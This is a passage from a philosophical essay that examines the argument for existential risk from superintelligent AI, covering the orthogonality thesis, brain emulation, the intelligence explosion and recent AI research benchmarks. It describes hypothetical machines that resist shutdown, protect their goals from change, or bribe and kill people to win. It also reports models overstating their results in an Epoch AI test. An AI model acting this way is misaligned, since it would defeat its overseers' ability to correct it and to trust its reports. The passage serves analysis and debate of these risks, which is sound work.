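
The other way to repair the argument is to mean instrumental intelligence in both premises. AlphaZero already has superhuman instrumental intelligence at chess, shogi and Go, but it poses no existential risk. Müller and Cannon ask what it would need to pose one. Greater skill at chess would make no difference, because a chess program has no information about the world beyond the board, including the computer it runs on.

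To be dangerous, a chess machine would have to understand that it can't win if someone turns it off, that more computing power would improve its play, and that its opponent is a person whom it could bribe or kill. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has described a chess machine that arrives at plans of this kind. These plans all fall outside what Müller and Cannon call the "frame" of chess. They take the word from the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI about how a system can tell what is relevant to its task.

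People change frames all the time. An adult playing chess with a young child might let the child win because the point is for both to enjoy the game, or might stop playing to deal with something more important. Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep redefining the problem as the battle changes and may withdraw from one battle to win the war. A machine that threatened humanity would have to be more like the general. They ask why a machine that can see what is relevant in so many situations would never see that its own goals are open to question.

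Müller and Cannon give the example of an imaginary, massively improved Go program. In their account, defenders of the risk argument suppose that the program could decide to rob a bank and bribe its opponent, or to kill all humans because that would improve its chances of winning. The defenders also assume that it could never think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to allow the first kind of thought and rule out the second.

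The comparison with an army, however, seems to support the risk argument. A general who withdraws from a battle has changed an instrumental goal, but her final goal is still to win the war. She can be superb at this without asking whether her side deserves to win, and very capable generals have fought for terrible causes. A dangerous machine would need her ability to look beyond the immediate task for better means. Müller and Cannon are probably right that such a machine would also be *able* to reflect on its final goals, but that is compatible with the risk argument.

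### The paperclip maximizer thinks it over

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that doesn't serve some goal. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goals, though he is unsure how often it would.

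Suppose the paperclip machine considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It will judge both goals by its current standard, the number of paperclips. If it expects to make a trillion paperclips by keeping its goal and a million by switching, it will keep its goal. Bostrom calls this tendency to preserve current goals "goal-content integrity." An agent will usually achieve less of what it now wants if it later wants something else, so it has a reason to prevent the change.

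The same reasoning can occasionally favor changing a final goal. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI captures the paperclip machine, reads its code and demands that it adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If the machine refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it finds. If the machine agrees, its captor will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden. Switching now leads to more paperclips, so the machine rewrites its final goal. The change is good for ecosystems, but the machine didn't make it for moral reasons, and a different captor could have demanded something much worse. Bostrom lists other reasons to change a final goal, such as becoming a partner others can trust or saving storage space by deleting part of a goal that will almost never matter.

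The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine couldn't realize that paperclips are trivial and give them up. Häggström answered that such a machine would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until it found a worthier aim by some more fundamental standard. This answer is consistent, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because any goal that a machine gives up on reflection turns out not to have been final. Häggström also admits that his answer is a little circular, since it assumes that stable final goals are possible.

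Readers who responded to Müller and Cannon's online announcement similarly argued that people revise only their instrumental goals. For instance, someone who gives up chocolate after reading about its fat content may have cared more about being thin all along. Müller and Cannon replied that they had no theory of how goals relate to one another, and that perhaps some goals have to stay fixed for anyone to judge anything. Human experience doesn't settle the matter, because it isn't clear that people have final goals in Bostrom's sense. Häggström suspects that people are flexible partly because they don't know what they want.

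The exchange also revealed a misunderstanding. Müller and Cannon took the orthogonality thesis to imply that a machine cannot even consider whether a world with much pleasure is better than one with much pain. Readers answered that a machine can consider any proposition without being moved by it. Häggström similarly distinguishes being able to consider a claim from being able to conclude that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but it would be too intelligent to conclude that it is. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go," it is false that keeping promises is always better, other things being equal. If "better" has its ordinary moral meaning, the machine may well know that keeping promises is better and still not care, just as an atheist can know which foods are kosher and eat pork anyway.

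Müller and Cannon also told readers they assumed the results of reflecting on goals would not be random. But results that are not random need not be moral. One reader imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become more intelligent but never agree on which country to favor, because their loyalties come from history, not logic. To show that a superintelligence would be safe, someone would have to argue that reflection leads all minds toward the same goals, and that those goals are good for people.

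The exchange weakened Müller and Cannon's version of the original argument in one respect. A reader objected that most people who worry about AI think a superintelligence *could* escape human control, not that it definitely would. Müller and Cannon accepted that this weaker claim might be enough and that the argument would then have a different structure.

### Could moral truth move a machine?

Häggström takes seriously one argument that intelligence constrains goals, though he doubts that it works. On this argument, there are objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn, and any such agent that learns them must act on them. He calls this the "Moral Realism Tall Order." If it holds, a machine whose goal is to make paperclips will eventually stop making them, unless the true morality favors paperclips.

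Many philosophers accept parts of this. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 65 percent of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned toward moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. Forty-one percent accepted or leaned toward moral internalism, the view that sincere moral judgments motivate the person who makes them. If the two views were independent, about 27 percent of these specialists would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

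Dung argues that even this group shouldn't expect a superintelligence to be moral. A professor of ethics might write excellent papers and give sound advice but not care about behaving well. Most internalists deny that her statements about what she ought to do express genuine moral judgments, not that such a person could exist. Similarly, if a machine says that killing is wrong while turning everyone into paperclips, an internalist can conclude that it isn't making a sincere moral judgment, which Dung says is "not comforting."

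Immanuel Kant connected morality with reason, so his followers would say that such a machine was reasoning badly. Bostrom can accept both this and Parfit's verdict on the man who ignores Tuesdays, because a mind can fall short of full rationality and still be very good at achieving its goals.

A more practical objection is that intelligence and morality might develop together. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion, based partly on evidence about psychopaths, that learning to respond to moral considerations is connected with learning to respond to other features of the world. If so, removing a machine's moral sensitivity might damage its problem-solving. The orthogonality thesis could still be true, because it concerns only what is possible, but the risk argument would be weaker if superintelligences were moral by default. Dung answers that being good at moral reasoning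 doesn't give a machine a motive to act on it.

In a later summary of his paper, Dung mentions the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great scientists supported Nazi Germany. This is weak evidence about machines, because those scientists already had ordinary human desires and sympathies, and the regime was driving many of them out of their jobs.

Häggström concludes that uncertainty about the Tall Order lowers the risk without removing it. For example, someone who would otherwise put the risk of catastrophe at 10 percent should lower it to 7 percent if they give the Tall Order a 30 percent chance of being true. This assumes that the true morality favors human survival. Bostrom's 2014 book considers the possibility that it favors turning matter into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. He suggests a compromise in which people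 keep the Milky Way and the other galaxies are used to produce pleasure.

### Where a machine's goals come from

A machine with narrow goals might seem safe however intelligent it becomes. Jebari and Lundborg (2020) argue in *Artificial superintelligence and its limits* that AlphaZero could never turn itself into a general agent, one that can act in many kinds of situations, because it lacks "productive" desires. A desire is productive if it can direct behavior in many different situations, typically by giving rise to new desires. For example, a hungry rabbit that believes there is salad nearby will form a desire to eat the salad. AlphaZero's desire for a winning position can only produce desires about moves. If it instead wanted to win chess *matches*, they point out, it would try to persuade people to play against it.

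The important factor is how productive the desires are, and a single very productive desire could be enough. A system can't learn such a desire, because evidence can confirm or refute beliefs but not desires. On this account, new desires come either from existing ones or from an outside influence such as a programmer or natural selection. An unproductive desire can't give rise to a more productive one, so AlphaZero would remain a specialist however much it improved itself.

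Jebari and Lundborg's argument doesn't exclude the paperclip maximizer. They count its goal as very productive, since almost anything can help or hinder making paperclips. They think nobody is likely to build such a machine by mistake, but leave the full case for that to others.

*Reply to Jebari and Lundborg on Artificial Superintelligence*, a post on a forum for AI safety research, objects that training can create new desires. An AI learning the video game StarCraft starts with no desires, and training adjusts it until it wants to win. In a complex enough training environment, an AI might acquire general agency the same way. This is a good answer because training is the kind of outside influence that Jebari and Lundborg allow. Their conclusion still holds for a finished program that can only pursue its existing narrow goal, but developers can change a program's goals by training it further.

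Experience with trained systems gives the orthogonality thesis some support. In reinforcement learning, engineers specify a reward and the system learns behavior that earns it. According to Dung, a system can become excellent at earning almost any reward, as long as rewards don't come too rarely. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles indefinitely instead of playing as the designers intended. This shows that a system can be very good at pursuing a pointless goal, at least in a narrow domain. Dung leaves open whether such varied rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. He also thinks a system's final goal would be harder to identify if it learned in some other way.

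Language models are the most important case, because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing before any reinforcement learning. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, so the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them. He thinks an intelligence without values could not focus on what is relevant and would face the frame problem, because a real situation has far more possible outcomes than any physical computer could evaluate. For the same reason, he considers a realistic utility function impossible to compute.

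Heylighen gives a good reason to expect language models to start out closer to human values than a goal chosen at random from all possible goals would be. But he also holds that these models have no goals of their own and get their goals from users' prompts. If that is true, the same model can serve many different goals, which is much of what Bostrom claimed. Human writing also contains plenty of cruelty, and a model has to learn about that too. A model may also know what people value without acting on it, as the example of the ethics professor suggests.

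*Architectural Wisdom* (2026) accepts the orthogonality thesis and for this reason proposes giving AI systems a separate "wisdom" layer to judge whether a goal is worth pursuing, while intelligence pursues it. Müller and Cannon would count this kind of judgment as part of general intelligence. But if engineers have to add it separately, they could also leave it out, and the machine might still be very capable.

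### Minds without fixed goals

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel rejects the idea that a mind maximizes fixed rewards. In *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, Goertzel (2015) argues that the words "in principle" make the orthogonality thesis nearly irrelevant. In principle, he says, the laws of thermodynamics allow your head to reassemble itself into a robotic three-headed chicken that loves the writings of Chairman Mao. He cares more about which goals very intelligent systems are likely to have in practice. People will build, teach and interact with these systems, so he expects that their minds won't be random picks from all possible minds. He finds it very unlikely that such an intelligent system would organize itself around a goal as stupid as making paperclips.

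Goertzel draws on *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) by David Weinbaum and Viktoras Veitas, which describes intelligence as a process in which many interacting agents become better coordinated and form new, larger individuals, without any goal set in advance. They see this process in beehives, human societies, the evolution of life and the development of brains. In their view, goals and rewards are sometimes useful for describing what a system does, but they don't drive it. Weinbaum told Goertzel that nobody can seriously separate competence from goals, because they "co-evolve and co-determine each other."

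As children grow and other people teach them, they become interested in different things, as well as getting better at obtaining what they wanted as toddlers. Goertzel thinks an AI that had to keep maximizing its original goal could not develop this way. A defender of the thesis could answer that some deeper human drive stays the same throughout, but would then need to describe that drive more specifically than "whatever the child ends up wanting."

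Goertzel also doubts that superintelligences would protect their goals, because competition could favor those that don't. A system free to create successors completely unlike itself has more options than one that must pass on its own goals, so it could probably create more powerful successors. This challenges Bostrom's goal-content integrity more directly than anything in Müller and Cannon's paper. It isn't very reassuring, though, since the winners would be the systems that cared least about what they became. Goertzel thinks that a self-modifying AI that started with human-friendly goals would probably not keep them. His optimism rests instead on building AI that is cooperative by nature, and on his view that an AI indifferent to people need not destroy them.

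Goertzel is more convincing about probability. The orthogonality thesis implies only that a superintelligence *could* have terrible goals, and he accuses Bostrom of repeatedly moving from "possible" to "quite likely" without much justification. Estimating that likelihood requires evidence about how people build and train these machines.

### What the thesis owes to computation

The idea that a mind's goals are separate from its planning comes from decision theory, in which an agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility. The theory usually takes the agent's utility function as given. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher Olav Vassend, who finds it puzzling that researchers have neglected the possibility of updating utilities, although nothing in the formal theory prevents it. AI researchers adopted this separation too. If an engineer reverses the score that a traditional chess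 program maximizes, the same search procedure will look for ways to lose.

Someone can accept that intelligence is independent of goals without thinking that minds are computers. Hume separated reason from desire about two centuries before Turing described his machines. Christians have traditionally believed in a devil who has great intelligence and terrible goals but no body or hardware.

People who think a computer could have a mind can also reject the division between intelligence and goals. OpenCog, the software system that Goertzel works on, has formally stated goals, but he says they only guide its behavior and that other processes can help redefine them. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell rejects the division because, she argues, reason cannot be separated from emotion. A trained neural network may not have a separate goal module, since its goals could be spread across the same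 weights as its skills. If so, training it toward a new goal might also change its abilities.

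## Which steps of the risk argument need minds to be computers

Someone who thinks that minds are not computers can still accept most of the risk argument. Only people who expect superintelligence to come from simulating a brain need the simulation claim. The constitution claim, or something close to it, matters for whether digital minds would have moral importance. Some other steps assume that the machine is a computer, but they don't require human minds to be computers.

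### The definition

Bostrom defines superintelligence by comparing performance, so his definition requires none of the three claims. In an endnote to his 2014 book, quoted in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, he makes no assumption about whether a machine could have "true intentionality," meaning thoughts that are really about something. He adds that it could, contrary to Searle, but that this seems irrelevant to the book.

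Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, makes a similar choice more formally, stipulating that intelligence means behavior, in the sense of the physical outputs a system produces. He argues that machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. To count as superintelligent by his definition, a system must be at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

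### Emulating a brain

Whole brain emulation means scanning a brain in detail and running a working model of it on a computer. Chalmers uses it to argue that human-level AI is possible:

- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If they emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
- So there will be human-level AI before long, unless something stops people from using their capacities.

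"Before long" means within centuries, and the final condition allows for wars, bans and lack of interest. Chalmers uses "machine" to mean a complex system of parts that interact according to laws. A heart is a machine in this sense, so the first premise does not imply that the brain is a computer.

The second premise contains the simulation claim. Chalmers supports it by saying that microphysical processes can be simulated as closely as we like. This is nearly the bold physical thesis, which Copeland and Shagrir regard as an open question. He could have assumed less, since an emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behavior.

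The physicist Roger Penrose rejects the premise because he thinks the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be "a computational system at all." If those processes are physical, engineers might build devices that use them too. Human-level AI could then be possible even if the simulation claim is false, but it would be an artificial brain, not a program, and might be much harder to copy.

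A stronger objection is that something nonphysical acts on the brain in ways that nobody can reproduce. Chalmers thinks consciousness is something beyond the physical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behavior in a way that would prevent emulation. He doesn't consider the matter settled.

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Bostrom published a roadmap for whole brain emulation through Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They list six assumptions about computation and neuroscience:

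- **Computability:** a Turing machine could compute the brain's activity, or the parts it couldn't compute make no relevant difference to behavior.
- **Non-organicism:** understanding the brain's components and their interactions is enough, without understanding the whole.
- **Scale separation:** an emulation can ignore everything below some level of detail between atoms and the whole brain.
- **Component tractability:** scientists can understand the components at that level well enough to simulate them accurately.
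- **Simulation tractability:** a computer that people could realistically build can run the simulation.
- **Brain-centeredness:** the simulation has to include the brain and some parts of the body, but not all of it.

Someone could accept the simulation claim and still reject most of the others. Scale separation, which makes it possible to predict large-scale behavior without tracking small-scale detail, is particularly important. Physicists can predict how a laser beam grows and fades without tracking each atom, but they can't do this for turbulence, because small disturbances affect the large-scale flow. Sandberg and Bostrom concede that whole brain emulation would be infeasible if the brain had no suitable cut-off below which detail could be ignored.

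Most participants at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop expected emulation to need a level of detail somewhere between networks of firing neurons and the concentrations of chemicals inside parts of each cell. They thought this would require scans with a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers. The two expected attempts at emulation to test the assumptions, since major discrepancies should appear if, for instance, the assumption of computability were false.

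The Future of Humanity Institute roadmap distinguishes several degrees of success in brain emulation. An emulation might behave like a typical human brain, behave like one particular person's brain, do a normal human job, have conscious experiences, or be the same person as the original. According to the roadmap, the first three don't seem to require strong metaphysical assumptions. A conscious emulation requires multiple realizability, the idea behind Putnam's functionalism.

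The risk argument only requires that an emulation can do the intellectual work, whether or not it is the same person as the original. *Whole brain emulation* (2008), a Conscious Entities blog post that questions the computability assumption, also doubts that a simulation of Stephen Hawking would be Hawking. It adds that even a simulation that was only 80 percent faithful would be "a fairly awesome thing."

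Emulation can't produce a superintelligence by itself because, as Chalmers points out, making an emulation more accurate doesn't make it more intelligent. Someone would have to run the emulation faster, make many copies of it or modify it.

### Engineering and evolution

Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have it, should be able to produce such intelligence much faster. He makes explicit the assumption that evolution did this "mechanically and nonmiraculously."

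This argument doesn't depend on the simulation claim. Engineers might imitate natural selection and produce a mind quite unlike a human one, just as aircraft designers didn't have to copy birds.

The argument's main weakness is that intelligence may have evolved on Earth by luck. Wherever intelligent beings ask how easily intelligence evolves, it has evolved at least once, so we can't infer from its existence on Earth how many planets failed to produce it. If nearly all of them failed, imitating evolution could be hopelessly slow.

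Progress in engineering is better evidence. In 2010 Chalmers wrote that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms and that human-level AI within three decades would surprise him. He doubted that programmers would write it directly, but thought it might come from machine learning. Since then, machine learning has produced systems that do long and varied tasks. METR, an organization that tests AI models, estimates how long the tasks that models can complete half the time would take a skilled person. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites estimates that rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026. These tasks are tidier than most jobs, but the gain is more than a thousandfold, and developers achieved it without scanning brains.

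Going beyond human level requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction doesn't qualify, because getting better at it wouldn't produce more intelligent children. Machine learning probably does, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Someone could resist this step by arguing that people are already near the upper limit of intelligence, or that our ability to create intelligence happens to stop at our own level. Chalmers finds both unlikely. It would be quite a coincidence if evolution had only recently reached the limit of what is possible.

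### Speed

*Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, an excerpt that AI Impacts published from Bostrom's 2014 book, compares neurons that fire at most about 200 times a second with processors that tick 2 billion times a second. The processors tick ten million times as often, but each one does only a little work per tick, while a brain has nearly 100 billion neurons working at once.

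Bostrom's high estimate from 1998 was that simulating a brain in real time would take $10^{17}$ operations per second. If one processor completed one operation per tick, simulating one second of brain activity would take it

$$\frac{10^{17}}{2\times 10^{9}} = 5\times 10^{7}\ \text{seconds},$$

or about 19 months. With Moravec's lower estimate of $10^{14}$ operations, it would take about 14 hours.

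Using many processors would help, but some calculations depend on the results of others. Suppose every simulated neuron had its own circuit. A real neuron firing 200 times a second takes 5 milliseconds per signal, and in that time the circuit ticks ten million times. If computing the neuron's next signal took 10,000 consecutive ticks, the emulation would run a thousand times faster than the brain. It would run ten million times faster only if each signal took one tick to compute and reached other neurons without delay.

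Nerve signals also travel slowly, at no more than 120 meters per second. A brain can't be larger than about a tenth of a cubic meter if any two parts of it are to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. A machine that communicated at the speed of light could do this within the same time at the size of a dwarf planet, according to AI Impacts' excerpt.

The simulation claim is needed to speed up an emulation but not an engineered AI. There is no simple way to convert processor speed into speed of thought for an engineered AI, however, because it might need far more or far fewer steps than a brain does. In both cases, the advantage is limited to work that depends on thinking time. A machine might design a drug in nine hours, for example, but testing whether the drug cures patients might still take months.

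### Copying and editing

AI Impacts' excerpt also lists advantages that come from being software. People could copy a digital mind quickly, with its skills intact, whereas a human baby starts from nothing. They could add neurons to one region of an emulated brain and see what changed, which would be much harder with a living brain. A billion copies of an AI could share their memories every hour if they all stored memories in the same format. First-generation emulations couldn't, because they would have no standard format for thoughts.

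Bostrom expects that nearly identical copies with a common goal would avoid the quarrels that hold back human organizations. But copying doesn't guarantee a common goal. Two copies of a selfish person would start out with the same character, and each would want money for itself.

Copying matters to the risk argument because a million copies of one good engineer could do work that no single engineer could. Copying an AI requires reading out its complete state and writing it into other hardware. This is possible for the leading AI models because they are software. Whether a human mind could be copied this way matters only for emulations.

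### The intelligence explosion

Chalmers breaks Good's argument for an intelligence explosion into steps. Suppose that people create a machine somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and that each machine can create a successor more intelligent than itself by at least the same ratio. If the ratio is 1.1, 49 generations are enough to reach a hundred times the original level.

Chalmers calls the crucial assumption a proportionality thesis. It holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If a 10 percent gain in intelligence allows only a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 percent above the starting point. He defends the thesis by noting that Turing designed much more than an average person would have, although their design abilities differed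 relatively little. This suggests that a gap in ability can have very large effects, but not that the effects stay as large at every later step.

Faster hardware could also speed up the process. Chalmers quotes an argument by Yudkowsky, from 1996, that assumes computing speed doubles after every two years of work by designers who run on those computers. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, then six months, and the series adds up to

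$$2+1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\cdots=4\ \text{years}.$$

Chalmers agrees that physics would stop the speedup well before it became infinite. A more immediate limit is that building a chip factory takes time however fast its designers think.

He thinks the most likely reason an explosion would not happen is that people or machines chose not to build the next system. On a later page listing his *papers on AI and computation*, he says that the article drew 26 commentaries and that the argument "holds up pretty well."

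Bostrom describes the same process with a ratio, in which $I$ is intelligence, $O$ is optimization power and $R$ is recalcitrance:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\frac{O}{R}$$

Optimization power is the effort put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The reading-group notes *Superintelligence 6* list reasons why recalcitrance might be low for AI. For example, a project can buy more hardware, and an AI that reads well could quickly learn from everything on the internet. Bostrom found the recalcitrance of algorithms hard to judge, since one last insight might suddenly make everything else work.

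If the system contributes to its own improvement, $O$ rises with $I$, and constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth. In *Don't Fear the Reaper*, Benthall objects that recalcitrance might also rise, because a system would make the easy improvements first. If $O$ and recalcitrance both rise in proportion to intelligence, growth is only linear. The table shows three cases in which intelligence starts at 1 and initially grows by 0.1 units per year.

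| How recalcitrance changes | Growth equation | Intelligence after 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | $dI/dt=I/10$ | About 148 |
| Rises with the square root of intelligence | $dI/dt=\sqrt{I}/10$ | About 12 |
| Rises in proportion to intelligence | $dI/dt=1/10$ | 6 |

The equation alone gives no reason to expect one of these cases over another, so Benthall examines prediction, which is part of many other skills, and asks how an agent could get better at it by modifying itself. It could calculate more accurately, until it makes no errors, and faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can't intelligently choose better starting assumptions, since it has only its data to guide it. The remaining option is to get better data, which requires interacting with the world.

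This is a good argument against the idea that a program could become all-powerful by rewriting itself in isolation, but it is weaker against an AI that can buy hardware, run experiments and read instruments. The limits could also be far above human ability. Nobody calculates perfectly, so an AI may have a great deal of room to improve before it reaches them. Benthall doesn't consider the argument decisive, but concludes that people worried about AI should pay more attention to who controls data.

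The philosopher David Thorstad criticizes the proportionality thesis more broadly in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*. He argues that one slow part of a process can hold up the rest, that huge increases in computing power have often produced only modest gains in performance, and that good ideas become harder to find. For instance, doubling the number of transistors on a chip has come to require many more researchers than it did in the 1970s. The doublings still continued for decades because the industry kept adding researchers. Copying AI researchers would be a cheap way to add more, so bottlenecks are probably a more serious problem for an intelligence explosion than the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

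*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2019) separates intelligence, an individual's cognitive capacity, from "techne," a more general ability to solve problems that includes the use of technology. Human intelligence has not changed much over history, but techne has improved enormously. Techne also varies more from person to person, so machines would probably take a long time to go from matching the least capable people to matching the most capable. The paper concludes that human organizations could control AI. A slow transition would give them more time, which would help only if people used it well, and the transition could still end in superintelligence.

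None of these objections is about whether a mind is a program. The argument for an intelligence explosion requires the performance claim only for AI research, along with returns that don't shrink too quickly. Anyone who expects an explosion soon also needs a view about what AI research consists of. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* explicitly assumes that much of this research reduces to software engineering, which current models do well.

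### What AI research agents can do

Two tests from October 2026 give apparently conflicting evidence about that assumption. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports that models did poorly at inventing a training method. The researchers chose a method from a recent paper, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, and asked models that had never seen the paper to find one as good. The best attempt achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The models also overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method, so it is hard to tell how much they could have invented.

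*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests the narrower skill of designing experiments and drawing conclusions from them once someone else has chosen the problem. In each of its eight open-ended tasks, the model acts as the researcher and a coding agent runs the experiments. The agent is the same for every model, so differences in the models' coding ability don't affect the result. The baseline for each task is the best attempt by a human expert, with 24 experts taking part across all the tasks.

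The best expert attempts used an estimated 2.3 times as much experimental computing as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to match them (95 percent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The model did this at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. It was probably better than the best expert attempts, but how much better is uncertain.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Sherburn finds no such acceleration in the models' final scores, which have kept doubling about every 14.6 months. Reaching a given score in half the time doesn't necessarily lead to a final score twice as high. Whether progress is accelerating therefore depends on which measure matters, and that may depend on whether computing power or good ideas are scarcer.

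The results of the two tests are compatible, since a researcher can be efficient at testing ideas and poor at coming up with them. Models also seem to be weak at choosing problems. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked models which of two AI safety research proposals was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, and the researchers agreed with each other an estimated 77 percent of the time.

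*An apple picking model for AI R&D* makes a similar distinction between deep improvements and shallower ones. One of its deep examples is Muon, a training algorithm people developed in 2024, which cut the time needed to train a small language model from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. In 2026 an AI method beat the best human version of a program used in protein prediction by more than 15 percent, though experts described its strategy as similar to what the best people did, "but executed better."

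On this evidence, AI speeds up parts of AI research but can't yet do the whole job as well as the best people. Epoch AI's result comes from a single invention, so one success by a newer model could change this conclusion. Neither test measures a machine better than people at every part of the job, which is what Good had in mind. The tests help show how near such a machine is, but not whether returns would shrink once it existed.

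### Whether digital minds would matter morally

A superintelligence doesn't have to be conscious to kill people. But whether it could suffer and whether a future full of machines would be worth having probably depend on consciousness. The risk argument is neutral about the mind, so it can't be used to settle either question.

Chalmers argues that an exact functional copy of a brain would be conscious. He imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with circuits that respond to every input just as the originals would, so the person's behavior never changes. If consciousness disappeared along the way, it would either vanish suddenly when a single neuron was replaced or fade gradually. If it faded, someone whose experience had turned black and white would sincerely insist that colors looked as bright as ever. Chalmers finds both possibilities hard to believe, so he concludes that consciousness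 would remain.

A critic could accept that experience would fade as circuits replaced neurons. The circuits are designed to produce the same speech and judgments, so the person would report bright colors whether or not they saw any. Chalmers answers that a conscious being could hardly be so wrong about its own experience, which is plausible but not proven. His argument also covers only copies of brains. A language model isn't organized like a brain, so it could lack consciousness even if every brain emulation had it.

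Chalmers's conclusion is slightly weaker than the constitution claim, which says that having the right causal organization is all there is to having a mind. He holds only that, in our world, anything with that organization is also conscious. Either view would make emulations morally important. Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological reject both.

This disagreement affects how bad some outcomes would be. Chalmers writes that replacing humanity with machines would plausibly be bad from our point of view, but that one could argue it would be objectively good if the value of a life depends on its intelligence and complexity. That argument is much weaker if the machines are not conscious. Human extinction would still be an existential risk as defined here, regardless of what comes afterward.

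The table includes the claim that a machine's goals could differ from ours, which doesn't depend on computation either. "Conclusion" means the step is an argument for the claim in that column.

| Step | Constitution claim | Simulation claim | Performance claim | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defining superintelligence | No | No | No | Nothing |
| Human-level AI by brain emulation | No | Yes | Conclusion | Good enough scans, models and computers |
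| Human-level AI by engineering or evolution | No | No | Conclusion | A method that people can find |
| Speed | No | For emulations | Yes | Fast hardware |
| Copying and editing | No | For emulations | Yes | A machine whose state can be read and rewritten |
| Intelligence explosion | No | No | Yes, for AI research | Returns that don't shrink too quickly |
| Goals that differ from ours | No | No | No | Skill that can serve many final goals |
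| Moral importance of digital minds | Yes, or something close | For emulations | No | A link between consciousness and moral importance |

### What Bostrom assumes about minds

Bostrom is arguably less neutral about the mind than his definition suggests. His 2003 paper *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* assumes "substrate-independence," the view that a system made of almost any material can be conscious if it has the right computational structure. He thought a computer would be conscious if it reproduced a brain's processes in enough detail, for example at the level of individual synapses. His endnote about Searle, eleven years later, also favors the view that machines can have minds.

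These passages show what Bostrom believes, but not that his risk argument depends on it. The 2003 paper needed the assumption because it is about whether we might be simulated, and we are conscious. The 2014 book's argument about superintelligence would be the same without the remark about Searle.

In Monomorphic's *Dreyfus and Bostrom. Four AI assumptions and two books* (2017), a reader of Bostrom raises a more serious objection, which concerns the argument itself. Bostrom writes about inspecting an AI's goals, suspending and resuming it, and copying it without losing information. These ideas make sense for software on a digital computer, and the reader describes many of his arguments as closely tied to the Church-Turing model of computation. The reader adds that Bostrom seems to assume that the methods of digital computing are enough to produce intelligent behavior, an assumption the philosopher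 Hubert Dreyfus criticized. The reader still thinks Bostrom's caution should be taken seriously.

Bostrom's discussion of speed also treats the brain as if it were carrying out a computation. In AI Impacts' excerpt, he infers that anything a brain does in under a second takes at most about a hundred operations in sequence, counting each neural signal as an operation. Someone who rejects cognitivism would probably reject that description of thinking, but would have no reason to doubt that transistors switch faster than neurons fire.

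A superintelligence that could outplan everyone would be a threat whatever it was made of, and Bostrom (1997) already allowed for one made of cultured brain tissue. But the usual claim that a superintelligence would be just as dangerous if it weren't a computer is too strong, because brain tissue in a vat would think with slow neurons and couldn't send a copy of itself to another laboratory over the internet. If superintelligence had to be biological, an intelligence explosion would probably be slower, giving people more time to react.

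A better reply is that the assumption is true of the machines people are building. Today's leading models run on digital computers, and their developers can copy them whether or not human minds work the same way. Being able to suspend and inspect a machine also helps the people trying to control it. If a superintelligence were made of living tissue, they couldn't restore it from a backup after a bad change, or test a thousand identical copies before trusting one.

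## The objection that computers understand nothing

In 2014 Searle reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the philosopher Luciano Floridi's *The 4th Revolution* for The New York Review of Books. Bostrom had set aside, in an endnote, the question of whether a machine's thoughts could really be about anything. Searle believed that the answer ruled out the danger. His review, *What Your Computer Can't Know*, concludes that the prospect of superintelligent computers rising up to kill us "is not a real danger." His reason, which the computer scientist Bill Hibbard quotes in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"* (2014), is that such machines have "no intelligence, no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency."

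Searle's reasoning runs roughly as follows:

- A computer only manipulates symbols, and even this is just a way for people to describe its circuits.
- So a computer is not conscious, and without consciousness it has no real beliefs, desires or motives.
- A machine can set out to destroy humanity only if it has a real motive to do so.
- So superintelligent computers will not set out to destroy humanity.

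### The Chinese room

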